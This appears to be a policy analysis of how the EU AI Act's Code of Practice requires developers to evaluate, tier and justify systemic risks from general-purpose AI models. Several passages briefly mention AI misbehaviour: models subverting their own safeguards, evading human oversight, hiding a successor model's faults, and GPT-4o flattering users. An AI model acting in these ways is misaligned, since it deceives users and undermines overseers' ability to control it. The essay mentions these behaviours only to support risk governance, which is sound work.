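A test has internal validity if its result is as accurate as possible within the test setting. To achieve this, the glossary suggests measures such as using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions, closely inspecting what the model did, and keeping test questions out of the training data. A small sample alone can make a result too imprecise to be of much use. If a model completes 3 of 10 hacking tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly be between about 7% and 65%. If it completes 30 of 100, the range narrows to about 21% to 40%.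 A developer that used the first result to model the ransomware attack could reach very different conclusions depending on which rate in the range it assumed.

External validity is closest to what most people would mean by matching a test to a scenario. The results have to be a fair proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. A Signatory can show this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from the real world. The definition does not mention scenarios, but judging how a test environment differs from the real world requires knowing which part of the real world is relevant. Suppose a developer tests its model on a practice network that has no security staff. The results would be a fair proxy for an attack on a firm with twelve employees and no IT department, but they could badly overstate the danger to a bank, where somebody would notice the intruder.

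Reproducibility means that the same inputs, code and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check the work or improve on it. A Signatory can show it by having third parties successfully repeat the evaluation, or by securely giving the AI Office the data, code, environment and elicitation techniques. Access to these materials also lets others test a changed scenario. If the AI Office thought the gang would have more money than the developer assumed, it could in principle rerun the tests with more computing time and see how much the result changed.

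These standards are general, and researchers are still working out what they require in practice. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* offers advice on designing, implementing, executing and documenting uplift studies and benchmarks, drawing on fields such as psychology, economics and biology that have dealt with similar problems for longer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published practices agreed by an international network of government bodies. Evaluators should report each evaluation separately, describe the elicitation they used, and include estimates of uncertainty. That would help readers connect tests to scenarios, because an overall cyber score that merges several tests doesn't show which attacks the tests resembled or how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

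### Testing the safeguards

Developers often rely on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its answers, because the model could otherwise help an attacker. They rarely argue that the model lacks the knowledge to do so. Under Appendix 3.3, the breadth and depth of the safeguard tests depend on how much the decision to accept the risk rests on those safeguards. The tests must include adversarial pressure, for example from jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a refusal) and from further training that removes the refusals. The Signatory must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

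Safeguard tests are model evaluations, so the elicitation rule applies to them too. In the ransomware scenario, the gang that builds a good hacking agent will also spend time and money on defeating the filter. If a developer assumes a skilled gang when it tests the unprotected model, but has only a few unmotivated students test the filter, it has in effect used two different scenarios and can't conclude that the filter stops the gang.

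Some customers also receive versions with fewer restrictions. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that biological evaluations have largely concentrated on the standard public release. Developers have paid less consistent attention to "trusted access" programmes, which can change a model's risk considerably. A test of the public version is a poor match for a scenario in which someone steals a vetted scientist's login. The report's first priority is for developers to evaluate these programmes too.

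### The people and the time

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Indicative qualifications include a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that others have reviewed or widely used, or three years of work in the field. Knowledge of the subject lets a team recognise when a test has missed the hard part of a scenario. For example, a programmer can check whether a model reproduces a laboratory procedure correctly, but only someone who has done the procedure would know that beginners usually fail at a step the instructions barely mention.

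The teams also need adequate computing power, staff and engineering support, partly so that they can find and fix bugs or refusals that make the model look weaker than it is. The teams must have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, testers may be unable to tell whether a model cannot help with an attack or is refusing to.

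Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example, not a fixed minimum, of the time appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. This covers designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. Four weeks is enough to adapt an existing set of hacking tasks to a new scenario, but not to recruit 150 novices and watch them work in a laboratory for several weeks. A Signatory that intends to release a new model every two months will therefore be inclined to use benchmarks, unless it starts the slower studies long before the model is finished.

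### When outside evaluators are required

By default, Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent external evaluators to evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the Signatory's own tests and to the same standard. Evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the Signatory financially, operationally or for management, and are free from its control when they reach conclusions. They also need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. The Signatory must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test inputs or outputs without their permission.

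There are two exceptions. The first applies when the Signatory has searched early (for instance, through a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notified the evaluators it identified, but still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second applies when, for that risk, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market.

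Whether a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" depends partly on whether the Signatory foresees a materially different scenario, so the Signatory's own judgement helps decide whether an outsider tests the model. But the model must also meet a condition on benchmark scores for cyber offence, and a company's most capable model yet will usually fail it, however vague the company's scenarios are. The exception is more useful for smaller or cheaper versions.

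The Code's list of information for evaluation teams includes the model's specification, relevant training data, test sets and past results, but not the scenarios. External evaluators must also follow the elicitation rule, and they cannot match the attackers in a scenario they have not seen. The sensible reading is that a Signatory must share the scenario, or at least the description of the attacker. The wording allows this, because "including" in the Code introduces a minimum list that can be extended. External evaluators may also want to write their own scenarios, and they would be more likely than the developer to think of ones it had missed.

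After release, Measure 3.5 separately requires a Signatory to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This duty again does not apply if the model is similarly safe or safer. The evaluators may publish their findings, and the Signatory's disclosure procedure can delay publication by no more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. They can test for uses that nobody had foreseen when the Signatory wrote its scenarios.

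The AI Office is still deciding who qualifies as an independent external evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, reports on a July workshop at which the AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations attended, and some suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. Financial independence can be difficult because a small testing firm may earn much of its income from the few developers whose models it evaluates. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change.

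The AI Office is also considering evaluators who work inside the companies. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, it invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders get the same kind of access as employees to models, staff and documents over a long period. The questions for the workshop include what evaluators should be able to see, what they may publish and which risks suit the method. An evaluator who can read a company's internal risk analysis and talk to the people who ran the tests can check whether the tests address the scenarios in that analysis.

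### What public benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines how many of the Code's risks developers would cover if they relied on well-known public benchmarks. The team reviewed public documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They then assembled 194,955 questions from five of those benchmarks and a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. A language model sorted the questions by which of thirteen capabilities and nine propensities, adapted from the Code, each could help to measure. The team checked the sorting method against a sample of 597 questions labelled by human experts.

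The benchmarks' coverage was very uneven. On average, 61.6% of their relevant questions concerned the tendency to "hallucinate" and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, leaving about 7% for everything else. No questions concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or the automation of AI research, all of which matter in loss-of-control scenarios.

The result is striking, but it partly reflects the team's choice of benchmarks. Almost 60% of the questions come from MMLU, a general knowledge exam in 57 subjects, and another 30% come from a test of social bias. Neither was designed to detect self-replication. The team's own review showed that OpenAI and Anthropic also used SecureBio's biological tests, but the team did not include these among its six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues therefore show that a Signatory could not assess loss of control with standard exams, but not that Signatories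 try to do so. Their conclusion that public benchmarks are insufficient "on their own" is suitably limited.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), described earlier, maps 19 public benchmarks to the four specified risks and also runs the tests. The team tested 18 models on 1,188 items and published the results as the Systemic Risk Index, in which a higher score means safer behaviour. They first used each item as published, then reworded or reframed it in four ways, and finally placed it in an invented workplace setting with documents and earlier messages. They excluded the original wording from the final score because models may have seen it in training.

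There are two ways to combine the results in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. The average counts every altered version. The "worst case" counts only the least safe response to each item. When the team switched from the first to the second, every model's score fell, by between 14 and 37 points. Here are four of the models, with scores rounded:

| Model | Original wording | Workplace setting | Average | Worst case |
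|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86 | 91 | 88 | 73 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79 | 66 | 72 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74 | 72 | 72 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72 | 52 | 60 | 31 |

Gemma and Llama look equally safe on average, but they are 14 points apart in the worst case. The workplace setting made DeepSeek's model behave much less safely and Anthropic's slightly more safely, so a developer can't assume that a plain question gives a cautious estimate of how safely a model behaves in a realistic setting. This is good evidence for testing models in the setting that a scenario describes.

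The size of the falls should be interpreted with care, because taking the lowest of several scores lowers the total even if no version of the question is especially dangerous. If a model responds safely 85% of the time to each of five versions, and its failures are independent, its average is 85%, but it responds safely to all five only 44% of the time (0.85^5). The relevant figure depends on the scenario. The worst case is the better guide for a criminal, who can rephrase a request until something works, while the average is better for an office worker who asks once and accepts the answer.

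The rewording may also have changed what some of the questions tested. A human rater compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. The figure was 67% for harmful manipulation, and only half for manipulation items that the team had reworded or put into a different register. These percentages are rough because each group had eight items, but they suggest that manipulation depends so much on wording and context that testers can change the harm by accident.

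The index also measures something narrower than risk. By default it reflects whether a model goes along with harmful requests or behaves badly, and not how much damage its answers could do. Users can mix in a general capability score with this formula:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is capability and *w* is the weight on capability, from 0 to 1. A hypothetical model with a safety score of 90 and a capability of 60 would score 90 when *w* is 0, 60 when *w* is 0.5 and 40 when *w* is 1. Even then, general capability is a crude proxy for whether the model can carry out the particular attack in a scenario.

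Neither study can show how good the developers' private tests are. Developers keep many of their most relevant tests secret, because publishing the questions would help attackers or let the answers leak into training data. Appendix 3 also requires forms of elicitation that outsiders running public benchmarks usually can't apply, such as extra training or access to versions without safeguards. Gaps in public benchmarks therefore don't show whether a Signatory has a test for self-replication, or how good any such test is.

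GovAI concludes that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risk, and that their results are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. For example, one company might compare novices who use its model with novices who use a search engine, while another compares its model's quiz scores with those of professional virologists. Both could then call their models low-risk even though they tested different scenarios.

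*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues more broadly that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Its complaint is slightly overstated for Signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and provide them to the AI Office on request. But the AI Office has to ask, and it could easily overlook a decision not to run a test in a long file of the tests that a company did run.

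## How a provider decides that a systemic risk is acceptable

After testing the model, a Signatory must estimate each risk, judge it against the criteria in its Framework, and decide whether to proceed. The Code leaves more to the Signatory here than it does on testing. It does not define "acceptable" or set a numerical threshold for it.

### Estimating the risk

Under Measure 3.4, a Signatory estimates the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. It must use methods that are at least state of the art and take into account what it learned from serious incidents and from its scenarios, tests and risk modelling. Samwald and colleagues accept quantitative, semi-quantitative and qualitative estimates and give three examples: a single label such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high" impact, and a range of probabilities paired with a range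 of damage in euros.

These formats differ in how much a reader can check. If a developer rates the risk from the ransomware gangs in its scenario as "moderate" without defining the word, the AI Office can check very little. Later events cannot prove the rating wrong either, because the developer could call the risk moderate after three attacks or after thirty.

Suppose the developer estimates a 5–10% chance each year that gangs using its model will cause 50 to 200 million euros of extra damage in the EU (these numbers are invented). The AI Office can ask how many gangs the developer assumed, how often they succeed and what a successful attack costs, and can compare the answers with crime statistics. It can also check whether the estimate rose or fell from the previous model. Over time, it can compare the developer's estimates with what happened. If the developer makes twenty separate estimates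 of 5–10%, one or two of the events should happen. If five happen, the developer has probably been underestimating its risks.

A range that readers can check may still be badly wrong. Even this range implies an expected yearly loss of anywhere from 2.5 million to 20 million euros. A percentage for loss of control would be little more than a guess and could mislead readers who took it for a measurement.

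A developer can also make a label easier to check by defining it. For example, "moderate" could mean that a competent gang could complete four of the five steps of the attack with the model's help. Measure 3.4 does not expressly require such a definition. The AI Office could hardly insist on numbers in every case, since the drafters list a one-word score as an acceptable format, but it could still object that a label with no stated meaning did not come from a state-of-the-art method.

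### Tiers of risk

The estimate does not settle whether the risk is acceptable. For that, Measure 4.1 requires a Signatory to define "systemic risk tiers" in its Framework for each risk it has identified. The tiers must meet three conditions:

- The Signatory defines them in terms of what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as the model's propensities or the risk estimates.
- They are measurable.
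- At least one of them is a tier that the model has not reached.

A Signatory may use criteria other than tiers only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four the Code specifies. For example, a Signatory assessing discrimination might limit how differently the model may rate job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name.

Companies already had similar thresholds for biological weapons. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, most published thresholds were based, with slight variations, on whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. A company needs a specific test to measure "significantly". For example, it could say that a model reaches the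 tier if novices using it complete a set of laboratory tasks twice as often as novices using a search engine.

A company whose model reaches a tier must apply the safeguards that its Framework outlines for that tier, but it does not have to stop. Because the company must also define a tier that its model has not reached, it should have a plan for at least one step beyond its current model. If a model reaches the highest tier, the company can add another above it.

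In its report on biological risk, GovAI recommends that providers map capability thresholds to named responses, which would be firmer commitments than a high-level description. If a Framework promised that at the third tier the provider would check the identity of every customer who asks about certain pathogens, the AI Office could see whether it had introduced those checks, whereas almost any new filter would satisfy a promise of "enhanced safeguards".

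Tiers have to be based on capabilities, but the risk estimates under Measure 3.4 concern probability and harm. Capability is the more practical basis for a tier because a company can measure it before release, whereas the probability of harm also depends on attackers and defenders the company does not control. A Signatory might therefore estimate a risk as "critical" while its model is still in a low tier. Measure 4.1 requires the final judgement to take the estimate into account, but does not specify whether the tier or the estimate should prevail if they conflict.

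Capability is also an incomplete guide to risks that depend on how a model behaves. A model that could evade human oversight but never tries is in the same capability tier as one that tries regularly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre argues that systemic risk assessment has to go beyond capabilities, and proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks. The Code allows Signatories to build a model's propensities into their tiers in this way, but does not require it.

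### Justifying the tiers

Each Signatory sets its own tiers, but it must explain in its Framework how it will use them and justify how that use "ensures" that each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For example, a company that treats a model below its third tier as acceptable must explain why a model just below that tier, with its planned safeguards, would not cause an intolerable amount of harm. To do that properly, it needs a risk model that connects capability to harm, and a view on how much harm is tolerable.

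Companies had published little reasoning of this kind by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Microsoft 10% for grounding its thresholds in risk modelling. Microsoft had acknowledged that its thresholds and safeguards should together reduce risk to an acceptable level, but had not shown that they would do so for any type of risk. In *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds. Both assessments come from outside the companies, and the AI Office's unredacted copy of a Framework may contain reasoning that the public version leaves out.

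Martino Lena objects that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms it has little power over and cannot easily compare between companies, because each provider takes its own position on what counts as "safe". This objection is largely right about the tiers. Two Signatories with identical models could both follow the procedure correctly but set different tiers and reach opposite conclusions. The AI Office can reject a poor justification, but the Code gives it no benchmark for how much risk is too much. To argue that a provider had accepted too much, it would have to rely on the Code's objective or the duty in Article 55 to mitigate systemic risks.

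### The safety margin

When a Signatory applies its tiers, it has to include a safety margin, as an engineer does who designs a bridge for more weight than it should ever carry. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take into account three kinds of uncertainty:

- **The sources of risk may change.** The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example through further training or better tools.
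- **The assessment may be wrong.** The testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past.
- **The safeguards may fail.** People may get around them or switch them off, or the model itself may subvert them.

Measure 4.1 does not specify how large the margin should be or how to combine the uncertainties. In an invented example, a company's next cyber tier begins when a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 44%. The company thinks chance could have lowered the score by up to 5 points and weak elicitation by up to 8. It also expects further training to add 6 points over the next few months.

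Adding everything gives 44 + 5 + 8 + 6 = 63%, so the company should treat the model as having reached the tier. But the company might argue that the two possible errors are independent and unlikely to both be at their largest. It could then use the usual formula for combining independent errors, √(5² + 8²), which gives about 9.4 points. The total would be 44 + 9.4 + 6 = 59.4%, just below the tier. Either method is defensible, and the choice between them determines which safeguards the model needs.

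The reference to past accuracy lets the AI Office test such choices. If outsiders got each of the company's last three models to score 12 points higher than its own testers had, an allowance of 8 points is too small. A company that records its estimates as labels rather than numbers will struggle to learn from its errors in this way.

A company can also build in a margin by applying stricter safeguards before it knows they are required. Anthropic did this in May 2025, before the Code existed. It released Claude Opus 4 with a higher level of protection while it was still determining whether the model had definitively passed the threshold that required that protection (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*).

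The size of the margin matters most, and is hardest to work out, for risks that nobody can yet assess fully. In recital (g), Signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where data are missing or poor. A Signatory with little evidence about loss of control would therefore struggle to justify a small margin on the grounds that its tests had found nothing alarming.

### Judging the overall risk

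A Signatory has to judge each systemic risk separately and then the overall risk. Risks that are acceptable individually may not be acceptable together. Suppose a Signatory accepts a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe from each of the four specified risks. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 3.9% a year. The Signatory would also have to explain why it accepts the 3.9% chance.

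Labels are of little use for this step because there is no agreed way to combine four "low" ratings. The risks may also reinforce one another. For instance, a model that is good at hacking could be harder to control if it began to resist its developer. The Code contains no method for combining risks, so the overall judgement is likely to rest on discussion among the people who decide on release.

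### Proceeding, or not

Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory may develop a model, make it available on the market or use it only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. A company therefore could not avoid the rule by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

If the risks are unacceptable, or the Signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must take several steps before proceeding. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safety or security mitigations, and then repeat the identification, analysis and acceptance steps. In the ransomware example, a developer might limit the hacking features to vetted security firms and add a filter that blocks requests to encrypt other people's files. It would then have to test the filter and judge the risk again. The Code sets no limit on the number of rounds, so the Signatory repeats the process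 until it finds the risk acceptable or gives up on the release.

A company can withdraw a model only while it controls the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model). Once it has published them, anyone may have a copy and the company cannot recall them. It therefore needs a larger safety margin at release. Measure 5.1 is consistent with this, since it requires safeguards to be appropriate to how the company releases and distributes the model.

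The rule's weak point is that the Signatory itself determines whether the risk is acceptable, and the Code does not require the AI Office to approve the decision to proceed. A Signatory that honestly but wrongly judged a risk acceptable could still have complied with Measure 4.2 if it had followed Measure 4.1. To challenge the release under the Code, the AI Office would have to find a fault in the Signatory's reasoning.

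### The reasons for proceeding

Under Measure 7.2, the Signatory sets out its reasoning in the Model Report in three parts. The first gives "a detailed justification" of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins. The second lists the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The third describes how the Signatory made the decision, including whether outsiders such as governments influenced the decision, and whether and how the findings of independent external evaluators informed it.

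Measure 7.2 does not mention scenarios, and it refers to evaluations only through the external evaluators. A Signatory therefore has no express duty to write "we accept this risk because test X showed that scenario Y is unlikely". Here are two justifications that a company might offer for its cyber risk:

- **Short version.** "The model completes 44% of our hacking tasks. With a safety margin of 15 points it remains below our third tier, and we have applied the safeguards that our Framework requires for the second."
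- **Long version.** "A gang of five programmers could use the model to break into a small company and copy its files, but in our tests it rarely got administrator rights. Our filter stopped most attempts to produce software that encrypts files. We therefore expect few successful attacks beyond those that would happen anyway, and the margin allows for a gang that builds better tools than our testers did."

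The long version connects the decision to a scenario and to particular results, while the short version connects it only to a result. A Signatory could plausibly argue that the short version is enough, because its Framework should already justify why a model below the third tier is acceptable, and the Model Report applies that reasoning.

But a short justification that mentions only the tier could be challenged. Measure 4.1 requires the acceptance decision to take into account at least the information from identifying and analysing the risks, which includes the scenarios. If the company's risk modelling had found that 44% was already enough to attack hospitals successfully, such a justification would leave out the most important fact and would be hard to call "detailed". The link between test results and tiers is firm because tiers have to be measurable, but the link between scenarios and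 the decision depends on how much detail the AI Office demands.

The second part of Measure 7.2 may do more to connect the decision to the evidence, because a Signatory has to work out what its conclusion depends on before it can list the conditions that would overturn it. A condition such as "the model's capabilities change materially" is unhelpful because it applies to every model. "Someone gets the model above 60% on our hacking tasks with publicly available tools" is more useful, because an outside researcher could show that it had been met. The Signatory would then have grounds to update its Model Report.

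The third part can show who had the power to stop the release. Samwald and colleagues suggest that one way to meet Measure 8.1, which covers responsibilities within the company, is to keep the executive who monitors systemic risk from also running research or product development. The AI Office would have an obvious reason to question a release decision if the Model Report showed that the head of product made it alone, over the objections of an external evaluator.

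### When a competitor takes more risk

Some Frameworks contain a "marginal-risk" clause, which lets a company relax its own limits when a competitor releases a comparable but less protected model. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, as opposed to the total, or absolute, risk. Williams and colleagues describe several possible baselines, including what people can do without AI, models from an earlier year and the company's own previous model. They consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure because it is usually easier to estimate than the absolute probability of a rare catastrophe, but they are concerned about using a competitor's model as the baseline.

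By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of these referred to this idea explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic and OpenAI had written clauses on lowering their safeguards when another developer lacked equivalent ones. Under its policy of May 2025, Anthropic might do so if the other developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds or was about to. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI set more conditions. It would have to confirm rigorously that the situation had arisen, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

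Microsoft and Amazon instead made the comparison part of their ordinary assessments. Microsoft considered how much a model added to the tools already available, including open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). Amazon's thresholds for CBRN weapons and hacking depended on whether a model gave material help beyond other public research and existing tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised Microsoft's approach because it made the company's risk assessment depend on other companies' risk tolerance.

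A rise in the accepted level of risk is harder to notice when the threshold is relative to what is already available, because every risky release by a competitor raises it automatically. Under a clause like OpenAI's, someone has to decide to lower the safeguards and announce it.

The AI Office discussed marginal-risk clauses with Signatories at the Taskforce meeting of 17 July 2026. According to CADE, it emphasised that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Two accounts differ on what the clauses cover. The one cited earlier describes a provider considering "advancing model capabilities" because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems, while CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a provider considering a change to its safety approach. These are separate decisions, since a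 company could continue to develop a model without weakening any safeguard.

According to both accounts, the AI Office did not rule the clauses out, but neither explains what would count as exceptional. The release of a less protected rival model is fairly common in this industry, so "exceptional" has to mean more than that if it is to restrict anyone. As with the March meeting, the statement is a guide to the AI Office's thinking, not a new rule.

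### What the Code permits

The Code expressly allows one comparison with a competitor, on security. Under Commitment 6, a Signatory does not have to protect a model against theft if the parameters of a more capable model are publicly available for download. Protecting the weaker model would achieve little, since anyone can already download a better one. The commitment on safety mitigations has no such exemption, and Williams and colleagues consider it less clear whether a company may use the comparison there.

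The rest of the Code suggests that a Signatory may use the availability of an equivalent model only as one piece of evidence. The specified risks include "significantly lowering the barriers" to an attack, and how far a model lowers them depends partly on what attackers already have. Measure 3.1 includes market analyses of other models' capabilities among the ways to gather information. A Signatory can therefore estimate a lower probability of extra harm if an equivalent model is already in circulation.

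But Measure 4.1 requires the Signatory to show that each systemic risk from its model is acceptable, and showing that the model only slightly worsens an unacceptable situation does not meet that requirement. The rules on "similarly safe or safer" models support this reading, because they rule out comparison with an older model if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. It would be odd if comparison with a dangerous model could excuse a Signatory from more obligations than comparison with a safe one.

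### The case for marginal-risk clauses

The argument for the clauses is that a safeguard is worth imposing only if it prevents harm. If a ransomware gang can download an equally capable model that refuses nothing, a strict filter on a company's own product prevents few attacks but still blocks security staff who have good reasons to ask the same questions. Williams and colleagues add that companies may fear a competitive disadvantage, although none of the frameworks they examined gives this as a reason.

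*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a similar case for models with downloadable parameters. A new open model adds little risk if its capabilities are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, so the framework reserves the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones. It also acknowledges that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines. A company that invoked a marginal-risk clause today would often lack the evidence to support it.

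### The case against

The first difficulty is establishing that the competitor's model is as capable as the company's own and has weaker safeguards. Companies find it hard to measure even their own models, and some of a competitor's safeguards may not be visible from outside. A company also has a commercial interest in concluding that its competitor is less careful.

Even if the company is right about the competitor, Williams and colleagues argue that relaxing its own safeguards leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. A gang that already pays for a well-known chatbot may not know that an obscure open model would help it more, or may lack the hardware to run it. It might also use one model to write software and the other to negotiate.

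The argument applies less well to harms that do not involve an attacker. If a model gives dangerous health advice, a second model that does the same exposes more people to it. Loss of control is similar, because each additional uncontrolled model is another chance for something to go wrong.

How much risk each developer adds depends on how large the risk already is. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* argued that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter replied with a counterexample in which each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, the first to do so determines the outcome, and its AI has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The chance of disaster is then (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or 89.3%. With two developers it is 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.9 percentage points.

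The post's author accepted the correction but replied that the simple version is more accurate when the risk is smaller. The arithmetic supports this. If each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, two developers together have a 1.99% chance and three have a 2.97% chance, so the third adds about a third of the total. A company can therefore say that it adds almost no risk only when disaster is already very likely, and a regulator should not want another risky model on the market in that situation.

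Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose five companies take turns to release a model, and each accepts 10% more risk than the riskiest model already available poses. After five releases, the risk is 61% higher (1.1^5 = 1.61). Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and contrast it with a sudden race to the bottom, in which one careless company leads the others to drop their safeguards at once. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023, would reveal the gradual increase.

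The objections to the clauses are stronger than the arguments for them, at least where a company wants to weaken safeguards that its own Framework calls for. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor reduces the danger that companies will compete by weakening safeguards, but it does not prevent a slow decline in which each company stays only slightly more protective than the least protective one.

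A Signatory that relied on a competitor's conduct would also have to defend that reliance under Measure 7.2. Its justification would depend on the rival model remaining available and poorly protected. It is reasonably foreseeable that the competitor might withdraw the model or improve its safeguards, so the Signatory would have to list both among the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

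## What the Model Report contains and when it is due

A Signatory that decides to proceed has to justify that decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. Five Measures set out the contents: a description of the model (7.1), the reasons for proceeding discussed above (7.2), the risk assessment and the safeguards (7.3), reports by outsiders (7.4), and developments that change the risks from AI more widely (7.5). The Signatory can refer to an earlier document for information it has already given the AI Office, and it can cover several models in one report if readers could not understand the assessment of one without the others.

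The Code does not set a length for Model Reports. In recital (c), Signatories recognise that the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, so a report on a model close to a dangerous risk tier should be more detailed than one on a cheaper variant of an older model.

### The model and how it should behave

Under Measure 7.1, the Signatory describes in general terms the model's architecture, abilities and tendencies, how it trained the model and on what data, and how the model differs from its other models. It lists the versions on the market or in use and how their risks and safeguards differ. It also describes the model's current and expected uses, including any use in building, supervising or testing other models. Those uses are relevant to loss of control because a model that helps test its successor could miss or hide the successor's faults.

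The Signatory must also provide a "model specification", a statement of how it intends the model to operate. The specification covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse requests, and the system prompt (the instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message). Measure 7.1 does not specify how detailed the principles must be, or which system prompt the Signatory must provide when it uses several.

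In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief for GovAI, Chan (2026) argues that the requirement is meant to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards suit the risk. Companies use specifications as safeguards by training models on them or placing them in the system prompt. They also compare a model's behaviour with its specification to notice when something has gone wrong. OpenAI, for instance, withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model began flattering users, contrary to its specification. On this view, a specification needs every detail that could significantly affect a systemic risk and can leave out the rest.

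That doesn't always require a long text. A rule against giving any information about building CBRN weapons, "even general factual information", is short and clear. An equally short rule against helping people obtain such weapons leaves open whether the model may explain how a nerve agent works. The AI Office would want to know, since the same explanation could help either an attacker or a chemistry student.

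Chan applies the same test to conflicts between principles, such as honesty and withholding dangerous information, so a company would have to cover only the conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk. OpenAI's specification has more than 30 principles, from which Chan gets more than 800 potential conflicts between pairs. That figure seems to count each pair twice, since 30 principles make only 435 pairs, but even 435 is far too many to document. One way to cover the relevant conflicts is to set a general order of priority, such as the developer's safety rules first, then the user's instructions, then any text the model finds on a website.

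Chan argues that the Signatory must provide the system prompts of all its own products that use the model, though not those that other companies write. These prompts can differ in important ways. Grok 4's chat prompt contained a rule on politically loaded questions that was missing from the prompt for developers who build on the model. An official who saw only the chat prompt could wrongly assume that both products had the same protection against manipulation. The Code refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, which is some evidence against Chan's reading. But its glossary supports Chan, because it defines "model" as generally covering all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the widely used ones.

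A company might also leave out an intention by mistake. An early version of Anthropic's published principles for Claude contained nothing about how autonomously the model should act. Chan suggests that the AI Office compare the specification with the company's advertising, its Framework and its tests. A company that tests for flattery presumably intends its model not to flatter, and one that advertises an agent's independence must have some view of how independent the agent should be.

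### The evidence

Most of the evidence comes under point (1) of Measure 7.3, which requires a description of the results of risk identification and analysis and any information relevant to understanding them. It lists eight specific items as a minimum, so a complete report may need more.

The Signatory first describes how it searched for risks beyond the four specified ones, and its assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into products. It then describes the pathways to harm it found through risk modelling.

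The report then describes the risks, with estimates of their probability and severity and a justification. The Signatory has to compare each risk with safeguards in place to the same risk when the model is "fully elicited", meaning that testers have brought out everything it can do. Suppose an unrestricted version of a model completes 15% of a set of hacking tasks, and the version on sale completes 2% because it refuses most of them. The gap shows how much the company relies on refusals, so an official should examine the tests of those refusals closely.

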